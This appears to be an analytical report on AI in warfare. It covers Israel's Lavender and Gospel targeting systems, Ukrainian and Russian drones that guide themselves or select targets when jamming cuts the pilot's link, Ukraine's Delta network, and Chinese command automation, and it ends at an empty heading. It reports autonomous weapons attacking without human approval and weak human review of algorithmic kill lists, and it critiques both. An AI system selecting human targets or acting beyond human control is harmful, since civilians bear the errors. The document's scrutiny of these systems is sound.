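The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects as targets, while Lavender concerns people. Both are decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that neither is an autonomous weapon, because people separately decide on each attack and carry it out.

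The Gospel combines data such as intercepted messages and satellite images, then suggests places that an armed group may be using. If an analyst approves a suggestion, a senior officer adds it to a "target bank". A former military leader quoted in The Jerusalem Post said that such software cut a week's work to 30 minutes when soldiers searched years of satellite images for signs of a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel.

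Lavender reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. Human Rights Watch thinks the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. Such software starts with a list of known members, learns which traits they share and looks for those traits in everyone else. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, a commander of Israel's signals-intelligence unit, suggested traits such as frequent changes of phone or address, though civilians also change both often in a war.

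This method needs further assumptions to turn resemblance into a probability. If 20 per cent of people with a certain pattern of phone calls are on the list of known members, and the list contains half of all members, then about 40 per cent of people with that pattern are members. If the list contains only a quarter of all members, the figure is about 80 per cent. The developers have to estimate what share of members the list contains and assume that unknown members behave like the known ones. Both the estimate and the assumption are doubtful here, because Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

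### What six officers described

That last detail comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. Four of them said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior.

According to the officers, the army in earlier wars bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and staff built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October it extended home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's listings and found that 90 per cent of the people had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the listings without examining the intelligence behind them.

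A senior officer called B. said the remaining check was to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Hearing the target's voice was enough. He did this dozens of times a day and said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from stamping the approval.

Checking that a target was male could catch a mistake only when the person listed was a woman. B. said that Lavender most often went wrong when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Any of them would pass the check. If a tenth of the people listed by mistake were women, the check would catch only that tenth.

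The 20 seconds covered only part of the decision. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of listed people and alerted an officer when one of those people reached home. Officers then compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit. Two of the sources put that limit at 15 or 20 deaths for a junior member in the early weeks. The 20-second figure is also one officer's estimate of his own work, so it is weak evidence about the average Israeli strike.

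The sources disagree about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save bombs, yet the approval to adopt Lavender's listings reportedly came about two weeks into the war. Another said the lists were used most widely some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. People working in different rooms could easily remember events differently, but the disagreement makes it hard to estimate how many attacks followed the procedure B. described.

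### The military's reply

In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It denies that the database is a list of people its forces may attack.

| Step | The officers' account of the early weeks | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a person as a fighter | Lavender's score passes the threshold | An analyst decides and may not rely on Lavender alone |
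| Check the identification | An officer confirms that the person is male | An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding |
| Weigh civilian deaths | Staff apply a fixed limit to all junior members | Staff assess each strike individually |
| Approve the strike | Permission follows if the expected deaths are within the limit | An operational commander decides, subject to law and orders |

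*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, likewise describe the tools as only a "very preliminary" part of targeting. It also notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Written rules cannot settle this dispute, because the officers allege that the army gave permission to skip the examination. Logs showing which intelligence each analyst opened, and for how long, would be much better evidence. The description of Lavender as a mere database fits poorly with a 2023 lecture by an IDF data-science commander. He described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The commander added that people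 make the final decisions, and neither side disputes that they formally do.

### Testimony and legal argument since 2024

The 2026 documentary *NAZA*, named after a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, draws on 24 more insiders. Its co-director Yuval Abraham also reported for +972, so the film is not fully independent of the earlier investigation. *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, a critique in Israel National News, objects that most of these witnesses worked behind screens and saw only part of the process. It also argues that an estimate of civilian deaths shows only that someone was counting them. That is a fair point about the estimates, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a fixed limit replaced the weighing of each case.

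In October 2026 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* published accounts from more veterans, which Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relayed. One veteran said that reservists who had never served in intelligence came to the Targeting Directorate to look for "the small fry", and that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook became a target. In this account people compiled the target lists, so the army's looser standard may have mattered as much as its software.

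The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to presume that a person is a civilian and to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that acting on the systems' output without sufficient scrutiny would violate these rules if civilians were harmed, and could amount to war crimes. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, went further in a June 2026 paper. They explained in a Netzpolitik interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), why they think using such software leads to systematic violations.

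US officials took a different view. They told Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the laws of armed conflict but had leaned towards autonomous processes far more than the United States ever had, according to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026). Because their government was supplying Israel with bombs, the officials had a reason to prefer that legal conclusion, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate Israel's reliance on machines.

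### What a 10 per cent error rate would mean

If 10 per cent of 37,000 listings were wrong, Lavender would have listed 3,700 people who did not belong to the armed groups. This count of wrong listings is itself rough. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could be between about 6.6 and 13.4 per cent from sampling error alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One source said the data used to train Lavender included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A checker who used the same loose definition would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as a correct identification.

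The 3,700 figure is not a count of wrongful deaths. The 37,000 was a peak that rose and fell with the threshold, and the army did not attack everyone on the list. Some people survived attacks, and some were away when the bombs hit their homes. The 3,700 also leaves out other people in the targeted homes. A strike that killed a correctly identified fighter and ten relatives would add nothing to it, though the strike might still be unlawful. The number of civilians killed in such strikes could therefore be far below or far above 3,700.

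A list's average accuracy can also hide where the errors are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 20,000 people with the highest scores include 800 mistakes and the next 17,000 include 2,900. The whole list is 90 per cent accurate, but about one in six of the lower scorers is a mistake, compared with one in 25 of the higher scorers. Approving the list because of its average accuracy would expose the people just above the threshold to a much greater risk of misidentification than the 10 per cent average.

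B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He may be right that grieving analysts would have made more mistakes, but neither he nor the army has offered an error rate for people doing the same work. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, points out that machine learning could in theory help analysts reach much more accurate decisions by combining intelligence on each target. Analysts would still need time to read the combined intelligence.

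### Who decided

Setting a threshold is a form of delegation. An officer who sets it at 80 decides in advance how the army will treat everyone who scores 81, without seeing any of them. That matters less if an analyst later examines each case, but if the analyst checks only for a man's voice, the threshold and the software in practice determine who counts as a fighter.

As White proposes, commanders can exercise judgment by raising the threshold when a mistake would do more harm. B. said officers lowered it on days when too few people scored high enough. The shortage did not change the value of killing a junior Hamas member or the harm of killing a civilian. He also said that when officers used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the machine began to list police officers and civil defence staff.

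Some of this authority moved down the ranks. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought it a serious decision, and said that senior levels did not make such decisions. He had taken the initiative to serve what he took to be his superiors' purpose, much as officers are expected to do under mission command. But he was choosing how many people to expose to attack, and the procedure gave officers little reason to ask whether each person belonged on the list.

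If the sources are right, the officers who approved Lavender's use knew its average accuracy and the officer who confirmed a listing knew the target's sex, but none of them had to know why the software had picked a particular man.

### Pressure for more targets

The Israeli air force had run out of targets in previous wars, usually within a few weeks. According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, the government created a targeting directorate in 2019 to build a bank of targets in advance. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said Israel had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The table uses totals from +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation of the Gospel.

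| Israeli operation in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| First 35 days from October 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

A soldier in the directorate told +972 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". In his book, Sariel imagined having 80,000 targets ready before a war and adding 1,500 new ones each day during it, according to Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*. Two people familiar with the operation told the *Washington Post*, whose investigation the NZ Herald reprinted, that when the army's target bank ran low in this war, it used the Gospel to refill the bank and keep up the pace.

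The demand for more targets may have come from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Two days into the war, the chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The exchange appears in TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a summary of +972's reporting by Turkey's state broadcaster. The summary is weak evidence because it is openly hostile to Israel and presents B.'s figure of 20 seconds as an average for all targets. But the exchange is consistent with B.'s recollection that superiors shouted, "Bring us more targets."

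The reports fit pressure to produce many targets better than a race to decide first, since they do not describe an enemy who was deciding faster than Israel. A junior Hamas member asleep at home is not about to make a decision that Israel must pre-empt. He may leave in the morning, which limits the time for the attack, but analysts can establish whether he is a fighter before he comes home.

Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises a defence by the researcher Amy Neustein based on time pressure. Israel wanted to press Hamas to release the hostages, its allies wanted the intense fighting to end soon, and it faced enemies on other fronts. She argues that relying on human checks alone might have led to cruder methods of attack. These were real reasons to shorten the campaign, but they did not determine how many people the army had to list. If a proper review takes two hours, 200 analysts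 working ten-hour days need 37 days to review 37,000 people and one day to review 1,000 commanders. The decision to pursue every junior member partly caused the shortage of analysts that the officers described.

The army had a stronger claim to urgency on 31 October 2023, when it wanted to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander hiding in a tunnel under the Jabalia refugee camp. A veteran who spoke to *Haaretz* recalled hearing, "He's killing soldiers right now". The army sent the strike to the chief of staff for approval because so many civilians were likely to die. It expected to kill or wound roughly 100 people, and another veteran later put the dead at about 250. The army therefore reviewed the strike at the highest level even though Biari was directing a battle, but it reportedly spent only 20 seconds reviewing targets who were at home with their families.

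## Ukraine's drones, where jamming is a stronger reason to delegate than speed

Israeli pilots over Gaza could rely on their radios, but in Ukraine both armies jam the signals that steer each other's drones. A pilot who has found a tank and decided to attack it may lose control of the drone seconds before impact. Software that steers the drone the rest of the way would solve this problem even if neither army cared about deciding faster than the other.

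This makes Ukraine a useful test of whether speed drives delegation. An army that delegated for speed would let software choose targets even over a good link, while one that delegated because of jamming would leave the pilot in control wherever the link held.

### How terminal guidance works

Most small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers. They said that portable Russian jammers protect valuable vehicles by blocking drone signals within 200–300 metres, and that hills block the signals of low-flying drones. Signals can also lag by two to three seconds, during which a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

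Terminal guidance is software on the drone that takes over the last stretch of the flight:

1. The pilot flies to the area and looks for a target on the video.
2. The pilot selects one, for example by flipping a switch, and a box appears around it on the screen.
3. One algorithm follows the target in the picture while another steers the drone towards it.
4. If the link holds, the pilot of some models can still make small corrections. If jamming cuts it, the drone carries on alone.

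The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module for guiding a drone to its target without a pilot costs $50–100. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration outside Kyiv in which the pilot let go of the control stick and an unarmed drone flew itself to a moving car. The Fourth Law's software takes over for the last 500 metres.

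At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers those 500 metres in 18 seconds. The maker of another Ukrainian kit, ZIR, claims that it can operate by itself up to 3 kilometres away, a distance that would take nearly two minutes at the same speed. If jamming has cut the link and a family's car pulls up beside the tank, nobody can stop the drone, just as gunners cannot recall a shell they have fired. Terminal guidance therefore leaves lethal authority with the pilot but can prevent the pilot from calling off the attack.

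### Software that chooses the target

A drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Jamming can push an army towards using such drones, because terminal guidance works only if the pilot sees the target before the link fails. According to CSIS, target-recognition software locks on from about 1 kilometre away in combat and 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. Both distances are well outside the range of a 300-metre jammer, but Russia also has jammers that cover much larger areas. A drone that loses its link 10 kilometres from the target must either fly to a place that someone chose beforehand or search for a target on its own.

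Russia's Geran attack drones can navigate by stored images of the terrain when Ukraine jams satellite signals, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). This delegates navigation, but not necessarily the choice of target. The table shows how much is delegated to other weapons.

| Weapon | What the software does | Range and numbers | Evidence |
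|---|---|---|---|
| Lupynis-10-TFL-1 (Ukraine) | Steers to a target the pilot selects | Last 500 m of flight; dozens of units use it | Maker's account and demonstration |
| ZIR kit (Ukraine) | Detects targets and locks on from 1 km | No published numbers | Maker's claim |
| Hornet (US-made, used by Ukraine) | Detects and follows vehicles, then steers | Over 200 km; more than 10,000 in three months | One defence source and one crew |
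| Molniya-2 (Russia) | Steers to a target the operator marks | Up to 80 km; about 2,200 launches in September 2025 | Russian reports |
| V2U (Russia) | Searches for and selects targets | 40–60 km; no published numbers | Ukrainian examination of captured drones |
| Test near Chasiv Yar (Ukraine) | Searched for, selected and attacked soldiers | Ten drones, around mid-2024 | One developer's claim |

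The best evidence that an autonomous weapon has been fielded concerns Russia's V2U drone. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, while those from October and November had no communication equipment. Nobody could have steered the later drones, though they might have been flying to fixed coordinates. But the V2U also carries a powerful Nvidia computer and reportedly runs a neural network trained to recognise objects.

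In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Bondar takes this as a sign that the group chose its own targets, but it happened before modems disappeared from V2Us, so an operator may have been involved. The software reportedly picks out vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion, which gives it little basis for telling military vehicles from civilian ones. The lack of a video link also leaves investigators with less evidence of what the drone attacked and why.

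There is much less evidence for the Ukrainian case. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, that ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their own links and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim and officially fields no such weapons. The article also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of terminal guidance. According to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, the official rule is instead that a human must make any decision to strike.

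Accounts of the Hornet differ on how much the software decides. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes a system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement" and cites a source who said that most strikes used its AI guidance and targeting. For *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, Okunev (2026) spent several days with a crew whose operator confirmed each target and placed a cursor over it before the software locked on. Both descriptions can be right if the drone can do more than this crew lets it do. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, also says that people play a significant part in choosing targets for every system now deployed.

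### Lost links, scarce pilots and cost

Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are the clearest sign that jamming matters more than speed. The cable gives off no signal to jam, so the pilot can steer all the way to impact. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A force that mainly wanted machine-speed reactions would have little reason to choose a drone steered by a person. The change is large, though price and supply also affect such choices, and one force's drones can't represent the whole army's.

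The cable also adds weight, which reduces the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. It would be impractical over the 200 kilometres a Hornet can cover, so the Hornet uses a Starlink satellite terminal instead. El HuffPost explains that a steep dive can turn the terminal's antenna away from the satellites, so the drone may need to guide itself even when nobody is jamming it.

Pilot skill is another reason to delegate. FPV drones are hard to fly, and Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying by hand takes long practice. Ukrainian officers and companies agreed that 10–20 per cent of attacks succeed without autonomous navigation and 70–80 per cent with it.

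If each drone hits with probability p, an army needs an average of 1/p drones per hit. At 15 per cent that is nearly seven drones, and at 75 per cent it is 1.3. Suppose a drone costs $500, and guidance software that raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent adds $100. The cost per hit then falls from about $3,300 to $800. For a highly skilled pilot who already hits half the time, it falls only from $1,000 to $800, so the software saves most where good pilots are scarce.

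These hit rates are estimates from interviews, some with companies that sell the software, rather than trial results. They don't quite fit the study's summary that strikes become "three to four times" more likely to succeed, unless the starting rate was 20 per cent. The higher rate would also overstate the software's benefit if it left out drones that crashed or lost their way before locking on. A hit means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may damage a tank without destroying it.

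Still, both armies have bought the technology in quantity. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range drones. Bondar found that every mass-produced Molniya, a Russian drone, has a basic version of the technology. The Molniya first cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the better-known Lancet, and Russia launched more than five times as many Molniyas as Lancets in September 2025.

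Cheap drones can also weaken the review of targets. Okunev reports that launching one of the scarcer Ukrainian drones takes days of planning and target verification, while Hornet crews hunt continuously along supply roads. Their unit claims to make as many successful strikes in a day as it once made in a week, which its deputy commander attributes partly to better tactics, experience and intelligence. A cheap drone removes the reason an expensive one gives its crew to check the target carefully, even though the operator still confirms each attack.

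### Where reaction time matters

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, does argue from speed. He told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia used AI for decisions and Ukraine refused, because machines decide in microseconds while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". But his company's staff said that people select the targets for the drone it demonstrated, so his argument applies to drones he expects later. He also has a commercial interest in the argument.

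Speed already matters in steering, because a pilot who sees a lorry two seconds late will struggle to hit it. That justifies letting software follow the lorry once the pilot has chosen it, but not letting software choose the target.

Speed matters more in defence against drones. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets stand near Kyiv to shoot at jet-powered drones on their final approach. At an assumed 500 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses the last 1.5 kilometres in about 11 seconds. The Fourth Law also plans sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones.

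These defences resemble automatic fire against missiles because the defenders have only seconds to act and may die if they wait. The targets carry no crew, so a mistaken interception will often destroy only a friendly drone, though debris or stray fire can still hit people. Such mistakes are a real possibility in crowded airspace. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that Ukraine's own jamming frequently disrupts its drones.

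Swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another, should make human control even harder, since nobody can steer ten drones by hand, but there is little evidence of their use. Ukraine had run only small experiments by early 2025, according to CSIS. Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer, has promoted swarm control since 2021, but Bondar found no sign of it in combat. She reports that V2Us fly in groups of six or seven and regroup after losing one. They may do this by recognising markings on each other's wings, though she acknowledges that this explanation is an inference from what observers have seen.

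### Delta and faster human decisions

Ukrainian forces have also cut the time to strike by sharing targets directly between units. In the US Army's usual process, a report goes up to headquarters and an order comes back down. An American who worked with the Ukrainians described for the Modern War Institute how units instead share targets through Delta, Ukraine's main battlefield network. One unit's drone can find a vehicle, an analyst elsewhere can identify it, and the unit responsible for the area can attack.

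Delta puts drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on a shared digital map that soldiers can open on a phone, tablet or laptop. Kropyva, another widely used program, gives artillery crews a digital map. Delta's Target Hub shows which friendly units can reach a target, and a commander assigns one of those units. The 8th Corps compared this to ordering a taxi, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026).

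| Who reported it | What they timed | Before | With Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy defence minister | Detecting a target and passing on the data for a strike | Up to 72 hours | About 2 minutes |
| 8th Corps | Reporting up the chain and waiting for a decision | Up to 3 days | Minutes |
| Battalion chief of staff, Khartiia Corps | Reporting a position and firing the first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes |

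The deputy minister's figures, from a Business Insider interview that The Lowdown Blog (2025) reposted, seem to compare a very slow case with a typical one. The Khartiia officer's estimate, from the New York Times article *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, is more informative because it compares the same everyday task before and after. It amounts to at least a fourfold gain. All three reports come from people who use or promote Delta, and none comes with published data.

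These gains came from removing written reports and waits at successive headquarters, not from letting a machine decide to attack. Officers nearer the fighting could act sooner, as mission command intends. Removing the officer as well would save much less time. If the officer takes 30 seconds to decide, cutting that step would shorten a strike that now takes three to five minutes by 10 to 17 per cent.

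Spreading decisions among many officers also gives them more time for each decision. Janes reported that Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, claimed Ukrainian forces used Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. If 200 command posts shared those targets equally, each would handle about ten a day.

Software already helps find these targets. Shmyhal said that Delta's automatic detection of equipment was up to 70 per cent accurate and took 2.2 seconds on average, according to RBC-Ukraine. If that means three detections in ten are wrong, an officer who passed them on unchecked would send many drones after the wrong object. Checking the video for 20 seconds would add little time to a strike that takes three minutes.

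Much of this technology began with its users. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, Delta was started to solve one practical problem and then expanded, whereas the Pentagon began with a central plan for connecting everything. Hvylya reports that soldiers became drone engineers because they could not wait for defence contracts, and that companies sell guidance as separate modules that fit many common drones.

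In Russia, too, volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages before the state paid for mass production. This bottom-up innovation complicates Work's prediction that authoritarian governments would turn to full automation because they distrust their own people. The V2U drone fits the prediction, but jamming explains its autonomy at least as well, since the enemy can't jam a radio link that a drone doesn't have.

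Letting units adapt their own weapons also carries risk. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders under pressure may come to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity before their superiors have approved it. If the software is modular, a unit could do this on drones it already has by updating the software or changing its settings.

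## China's plans for faster command, and wargames in which both sides delegate

Americans who predict that a rival will let machines make lethal decisions usually mean China. If China does so, a US force that keeps people in those decisions may face a faster opponent. The premise that rivals will delegate would lose its most important example if China kept people in them too. Chinese officers have written a great deal about fast, automated war, but China has not fought a major war since 1979, so most of the evidence is about plans.

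### Intelligentised warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation brought in advanced machinery such as tanks and aircraft. Informatisation connects these machines through networks and data. Intelligentisation adds AI to analyse the data, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA is now working on the second and third stages together, and expects them to lead to what it calls "intelligentised warfare".

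Two Chinese concepts show how the PLA would use faster command. In system destruction warfare, it would paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, networks and command posts that the enemy's forces rely on to work together. The Pentagon believes this is probably China's "principal theory guiding its way of war". In multi-domain precision warfare, AI would help to find the weak points in the enemy's system. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) concludes that the PLA, like the US military, is experimenting with AI to speed up and improve its OODA loop. Destroying the enemy's command posts would also slow the enemy's loop, which is half the purpose of decision-centric warfare.

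The Washington Times (2026) reported on an article by Chai Shan in the Liberation Army News, or PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. Chai called the future form of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized". The US Air Force think tank that translated the article said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The article is therefore good evidence of what PLA officers are supposed to believe, though weak evidence of the PLA's capabilities. American officers also call such a future inevitable. If each side treats the other's forecasts as plans, both may hurry for that reason alone.

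### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement documents are closer to practice than newspaper articles are. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids, especially from companies that had not worked with it before.

Several requests were for decision-support systems. One would help commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Others would predict political tension from news and social media, match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, or control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The targeting requests mostly concerned the find, fix and track steps of the kill chain. Many were for ways to detect ships and submarines, an area where the United States is strong.

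Software of this kind would do much of the work of identifying targets but would not take over approving the attack. Drone swarms might go further. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* describes plans for groups of drones that identify and track targets and coordinate attacks independently. It is unclear from that description whether a person would have to approve each attack.

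A request shows what a unit wanted, but the unit may never have received it. Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but their collection excludes classified documents, where the most sensitive projects would probably appear. The documents have since gone offline and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check the study's interpretation.

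Analysts disagree about how much of this already works. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, expects that in a future crisis the PLA could use "highly resilient, advanced command information systems" and exploit weaknesses in American and NATO ones. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, finds a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated with AI and what it expects. Both could be right, since a network can carry orders reliably long before AI can give good advice over it.

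### Outpacing the Americans and making up for weak officers

One of the PLA's two motives for automating command is competition with the United States. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles published between 2020 and 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. It found that Chinese defence scholars see AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the US military, though they described many obstacles.

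Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA also views decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses it perceives in its officer corps. The Chinese military press calls these weaknesses the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand a superior's intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises.

Those are the abilities a captain needs for mission command. An army that thinks its captains lack them has a reason to delegate to software even when it doesn't need to decide quickly. Delegating may keep junior officers weak by taking away their practice at planning.

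*AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, adds that China uses AI for detailed wargames, predictive models and war planning as a substitute for combat experience. The Takshashila Institution calls this a shortcut that may hide deeper problems in training, cooperation between the services and campaign design.

The objection is strong. People who have not fought a modern war must guess how one would go when they build a simulation, and software trained on the simulation learns their guesses. If they assume that supply ships always arrive, the software will plan as though they do. An officer who can't judge a situation will also struggle to tell when the software has misjudged it. Such an officer might still do better by following decent software than by planning alone, at least for routine work, but their approval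 would be a poor safeguard.

### Party control and Chinese doubts

The PLA is the army of the Communist Party. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) records that after China broke up its Strategic Support Force, a leader of one of the successor forces promised that the new force would obey the Party's Central Committee, the Central Military Commission and Xi Jinping. Political officers share authority with commanders throughout the PLA.

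Work predicted that distrustful authoritarian governments would automate fully. The procurement study that The Decoder describes gives this some support, since it found that China's leaders do not trust their own chain of command and fear being overwhelmed in a fast conflict. Software could let them watch distant units and send orders directly. But that would move decisions up to Beijing, whereas an autonomous weapon makes them at the front.

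A drone that decided to fire on an American ship would take a decision away from the Party, much as a disobedient captain would. Although the Party could write the drone's firing rules, and a drone has no political ambitions, nobody can write a rule for every encounter at sea, and a mistake could start a war the Party did not want. China therefore seems likely to automate planning and missile defence first, and to be slower to let weapons decide when to start a fight. This is an inference from the Party's interests, since no published Chinese order sets out such a sequence.

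FPRI notes that even the PLA Daily has acknowledged risks in relying on AI for command. Takshashila Institution summarises another article in that newspaper, which discussed using ChatGPT in war for basic tasks such as data analysis and decision support. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts China among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

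That commitment does not cover a drone attacking a lorry. At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so an autonomous weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition.

There is good evidence that China wants to use machines to speed up and improve command, but no comparable evidence that the PLA has authorized weapons to choose human targets or that it has ruled this out.

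### How two automated forces could escalate

If both sides automated, the outcome would depend heavily on how their systems reacted to each other. The fear of a "flash war" comes from the 2010 Flash Crash, a market collapse that did not require any single program to malfunction.

US regulators reported that an investment fund had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and traded them back and forth within seconds. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster still. The price of the futures began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds.

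A simple model shows how speed affects such a spiral. Suppose each reply is k times as strong as the move before it. After n replies, the violence is kⁿ times its original level. If k is 1.5, ten replies multiply it by about 58. Machines that reply every two seconds would reach that level in 20 seconds. Governments that took ten minutes over each reply would need 100 minutes and might reconsider along the way. If k is 0.8, ten replies reduce the violence to about a tenth of its original level, whether they take seconds or hours.

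In this model, a crisis grows because each reply is stronger than the move before it. Speed makes this more dangerous because it leaves no time for a person to notice the pattern and break it.

In the model, one side can also stop the spiral alone. If Red's replies are 1.5 times as strong as Blue's last move and Blue's are 0.6 times as strong as Red's, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 0.9 and the exchange dies down. Breaking Defense reported that experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution similarly thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels, even if China refused to do the same or broke a promise to do so.

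This weakens the claim that a force that holds back must lose. But that game's rules were meant to prevent collisions and accidental escalation, and once a battle has begun, Blue might lose ships by responding mildly.

Safety rules that help even when the other side cheats are especially useful because cheating would be hard to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a government can change a drone's settings after the inspectors leave. In the two-player example, a mutual promise to keep people in charge was fragile for the same reason.

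### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

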